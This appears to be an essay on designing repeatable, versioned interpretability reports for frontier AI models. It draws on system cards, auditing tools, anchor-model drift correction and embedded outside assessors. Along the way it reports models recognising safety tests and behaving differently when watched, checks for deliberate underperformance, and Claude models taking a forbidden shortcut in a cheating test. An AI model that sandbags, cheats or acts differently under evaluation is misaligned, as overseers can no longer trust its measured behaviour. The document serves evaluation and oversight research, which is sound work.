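Anthropic's cards also compare SAE latents between checkpoints of the same training run. Researchers look at the latents whose activity has risen or fallen most and describe the notable ones. For Sonnet 4.5, this revealed a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. For Opus 4.6, latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, and nothing looked particularly concerning. This method is good for noticing unexpected changes, but because researchers choose which latents to describe, the results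 of two reviews can't be compared quantitatively.

Anthropic has changed the measurements again in newer cards. In June 2026, it introduced "new and more detailed measurements" of evaluation awareness for Mythos 5. It reports that Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Even measures of what models write can conflict. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7, while data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

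Together, these cards support the claim that recent Claude models often represent tests internally, but they do not show how much this changed between releases.

### Parts of the Opus 4.6 card that a frozen report could copy

Anthropic's behavioural audit is closer to a repeatable test. For one group of scores in the Opus 4.6 card, the same older model conducted and graded the same set of about 2,400 investigations on each model. Anthropic retested earlier Claude models alongside the new one, so readers can compare scores within that card. A white-box report could use the same design.

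The card also gives a rule for spotting a decline between checkpoints. To look for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic flagged every dangerous-capability task where the 30th percentile of an earlier snapshot's scores exceeded the 70th percentile of a later one's. Eight of about 200 tasks met this rule. Refusals explained three, and other ordinary causes, such as a quirk that appeared only in short contexts, explained three more. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the other two but judged that they were probably harmless variation. An interpretability report would also need a fixed rule for what counts as a decline, followed by a search for ordinary causes.

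### What OpenAI repeats

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) covers static evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. The static evaluations, which measure known risks, are the most similar to a frozen benchmark. OpenAI discusses evaluation awareness when considering whether these tests predict real behaviour, but the document has no separate section on model internals.

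OpenAI's monitoring partly relies on model internals. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is a set of activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity and an agent that investigates it. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

Recorded incidents would be useful frozen data. A developer could run the same transcripts through each new checkpoint and report how well the old probe and a refitted one detect the problem. However, an older model wrote the transcripts, so the new checkpoint would be reading another model's actions. Its activations might differ when it takes such actions itself.

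OpenAI also repeats behavioural tests from release to release. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow.

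He may be right, but awareness does not always make a model look better. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied looked worse in tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. OpenAI is starting to track this gap directly. An interpretability report could similarly give each probe's accuracy on both test and real transcripts.

### Models with public weights

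Outside researchers can test the internals of any model whose weights are public, without asking the developer. In June 2026, the research lab Neo Research reported that Chinese models had begun to recognise safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, writes that their evaluation awareness had risen from near zero to close to that of US models in a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 as another of the models. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Because both models have public weights, another group could look for this unspoken awareness in their activations.

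Public tools such as the Gemma Scope SAEs reduce the resources needed for such work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders for popular open models, along with their training code. But tracking across checkpoints requires tools built by the same recipe for each one, so a public training recipe is more useful than a public SAE.

The Gemma Scope SAEs also provide little information about Gemini, Google's main commercial model. Its weights are not public, so outsiders cannot run those SAEs on it or train new ones for it.

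### Published numbers can change

System cards are hard to compare even on ordinary benchmarks. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examines 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words in total. It reports that developers often test different things, and that scores on the same benchmark may come from different versions, task subsets, tools or amounts of reasoning.

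A card can also change after publication. Two days after releasing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "high" reasoning effort, not "max". Anyone who had copied the settings from the first version would have run the benchmark at a different effort from the one that produced the best result.

Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp score of Opus 4.6's best single-agent configuration from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check led it to mark three answers wrong. According to the changelog in a later version of the card, Anthropic rechecked only that configuration, so comparing its score with those of the other configurations now mixes two checking methods.

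These corrections are small, and publishing them is good practice. But a difference of 0.24 points would matter for some interpretability metrics, since Chanin's threshold for RAVEL disentanglement is 0.4 points on the same scale. A frozen report should therefore have its own version number, keep every old version available, and identify each file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file does.

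### What a frozen report should contain

| Part of the report | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weights, and whether this is the snapshot that customers use |
| Data and code | Hash of every file, and the version of every software package |
| Judge and investigator | Exact model versions, prompts, sampling settings and any announced shutdown dates |
| Tool recipe | Training data, number of steps, rule for choosing layers, search for settings, and compute used |
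| Refits | Scores from at least five tools per checkpoint, trained with different seeds |
| Configurations | Scores for every layer, width and sparsity level, including failed runs |
| Anchor models | New scores for the same old models |
| Black-box baseline | The score achievable without internals, such as word counts or chat alone |
| Minimum reliable difference | The threshold, including noise from refitting as well as from the test |
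| Next version | Conditions for retiring the benchmark, and the plan for linking old scores to new ones |

The snapshot matters because developers test several before a release. Most results in the Opus 4.6 card are for the final snapshot. However, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot for a compute-intensive check for hidden information in the model's written reasoning, and said it expected similar results on the final model. That is reasonable, but a difference between two reports could then come from training that happened after the earlier snapshot.

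More training usually produces a better tool, so the recipe should fix the number of training tokens, and the report should give the GPU-hours used, which will rise with the size of the model. If a developer decides that a larger model needs more tokens, it should publish scores at both the old and the new token counts.

A developer can compute a word-count baseline once and reuse it as long as the texts stay the same. In an auditing game, the baseline can change with a new investigator or target, so the developer has to remeasure the investigator's success with chat alone for each report.

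### Correcting for drift with an anchor model

The anchor is an old, unchanged model that the developer tests again for every report. If its score moves by more than noise would explain, something in the procedure has changed. The developer can then subtract the anchor's change from the change between releases:

$$\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = (s_2 - s_1) - (a_2 - a_1)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the old and new releases, each from its own report, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the anchor's scores in the same two reports.

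In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes an automated interpretation score in spring and another in autumn, after the original judge has been shut down and replaced.

| | Spring report | Autumn report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current release | 0.780 | 0.744 | −0.036 |
| Anchor model | 0.800 | 0.788 | −0.012 |

The corrected change is $-0.036 - (-0.012) = -0.024$, so two thirds of the apparent decline survives.

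The correction also adds noise. Suppose every score is the average of five refits, and single refits have a standard deviation of 0.010. Each average then has a standard error of $0.010/\sqrt{5} = 0.0045$. The uncorrected change combines two averages, so its minimum reliable difference is about 0.015. The corrected change combines four, which raises the threshold to about 0.019. The remaining decline of 0.024 still exceeds this threshold.

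The anchor's decline of 0.012 is less than 0.015, so the developer cannot be sure that the procedure changed. The developer should still apply the correction if the registered plan calls for it, because correcting only when the result looks better afterwards would bias the series. With 20 refits of the anchor in each report, the threshold for the corrected change would fall to about 0.014, and the extra refits take little compute if the anchor is a small model.

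The kinds of drift a developer can detect depend on how it reruns the anchor. Rescoring the anchor's stored SAEs reveals changes in the test, such as a stricter judge. Training new SAEs on the anchor also reveals changes in the training software. If the stored SAEs still score 0.800 but the new ones score 0.788, the drop probably comes from the training or from chance differences between refits.

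### What the correction assumes

Subtracting the anchor's change is correct only if the new procedure would have changed the old release's score by the same amount:

$$f(M_1, P_2) - f(M_1, P_1) = f(A, P_2) - f(A, P_1)$$

Here $M_1$ is the old release, $A$ is the anchor, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two procedures, meaning everything except the model.

This is most plausible when the anchor and the release have similar scores. With the original anchor near 0.800, the decline is about 0.024 whether the new judge lowers all scores by a fixed amount or by a fixed percentage. If the anchor had instead scored 0.400 in spring and 0.388 in autumn, subtracting its change would still leave a decline of 0.024. But the anchor's score would have fallen by 3%. If the new judge lowered all scores by that percentage, the old release would have scored about 0.757 in autumn, which leaves a decline of only 0.013.

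A small test in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how badly the assumption can fail. Two Claude models worked in an environment designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2.

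Suppose someone had added this line by mistake between two reports, with Fable 5.1 as the anchor. The reports would show a drop of 50 points, from 57% to 7%. Correcting for the anchor's 4-point change would leave 46 points, twice the 23-point difference between the models without the line. The author calls the results very tentative, and they cover only this one environment. But a black-box baseline in an auditing game could shift in the same way if the wording of its prompts changed.

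An anchor also cannot reveal problems that affect only the new checkpoint. Its weights never change, so benchmark answers in newer training data cannot affect its score, and it cannot show that the fitting recipe suits a new architecture badly. Using several anchors does not fix this, but it helps show whether drift varies between models. One should be a small open model, so that outsiders can reproduce its score, and another should be an older release from the same developer.

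A developer that has kept the previous release can rerun it under the new procedure, as suggested for secret test sets. The developer then doesn't have to assume that drift affects every model equally. The anchor is still useful for detecting drift and for comparisons with releases that nobody can run any more.

### Retiring and linking versions

Every frozen benchmark will eventually need replacing, so the developer should write down in advance the conditions for replacing it. Reasonable conditions include scores so close to the maximum that no reliable improvement is possible, evidence that answers have leaked, and the loss of a judge or software package that the test needs.

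New kinds of failure are another reason to add tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and made other changes before restoring it. A frozen interpretability report can show whether a model has changed on the old questions, but somebody has to keep adding new questions to catch new kinds of failure.

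To link two versions of a benchmark, the developer should run both on the old and new releases and on the anchors for at least one report. If the old version gives 0.78 and the new one 0.61 on the same checkpoint, the offset between the two scales is 0.17 at that point. The developer needs more than one checkpoint to see whether the offset is stable. If the old version shows a reliable decline between two releases and the new version a reliable improvement, the versions measure different things, and the developer should start a new series.

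Errors accumulate along a chain of links. If each link has a standard error of 0.006 and the errors are independent, a comparison across four links has a standard error of $0.006 \times \sqrt{4} = 0.012$ from linking alone. Running the oldest available release on the newest version avoids this accumulation, which is another reason to keep old checkpoints working.

### Who could test a closed model

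The developer can run the whole report at the lowest cost because it already has the weights and the hardware, and it doesn't have to share confidential information with anyone outside the company. But readers have to trust it to use the registered settings, publish every run and test the same model it sells. Publishing a hash of the weights helps only if somebody outside the company can check it.

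Outside contractors have recently gained more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks with a handful of models. They can read the models' raw reasoning, review some internal evaluations and use some of their own tools. The terms do not mention access to weights or activations, which SAEBench and MIB would require. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

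Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it could still publish a report on released checkpoints. The redactions could be a greater obstacle, because a full SAE recipe includes the number of layers and the size of the activations, which a company may want to keep secret. The contractor could publish a hash of the configuration file and give the file itself to a trusted third party. In this pilot, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

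Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which would let readers see whether a missing score was the assessor's choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

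Six weeks of access could be enough for one report, but a series needs access at every release for years. A contractor that depends on the developer's approval each time has a reason to avoid conflict. A multi-year agreement with a fixed list of tests would reduce this pressure, as would requiring the report to record any release to which the developer refused access.

A government institute would depend less on a developer's goodwill for funding, and could run the same secret tests on models from several companies. The Opus 4.6 card already includes results from outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute and by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. For white-box work, the institute would also need interpretability staff and either secure access to the developer's machines or a secure place to keep the weights. Developers may worry about leaks, and the public would have to accept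 that the government might withhold some results for security reasons.

The weights do not have to leave the company under any of these arrangements. An institute or contractor could supply the code and secret prompts, supervise the run on the developer's machines and take away only the scores. Because the prompts would be on those machines, the supervisors would have to stop the developer from copying them. They would also need to check that the tested model is the one customers use, for example by sending the same ordinary questions to the tested checkpoint and the public service and comparing the answers. Random sampling and hidden system prompts make an exact match unlikely, so this check would catch a very different model more reliably than a slightly altered one.
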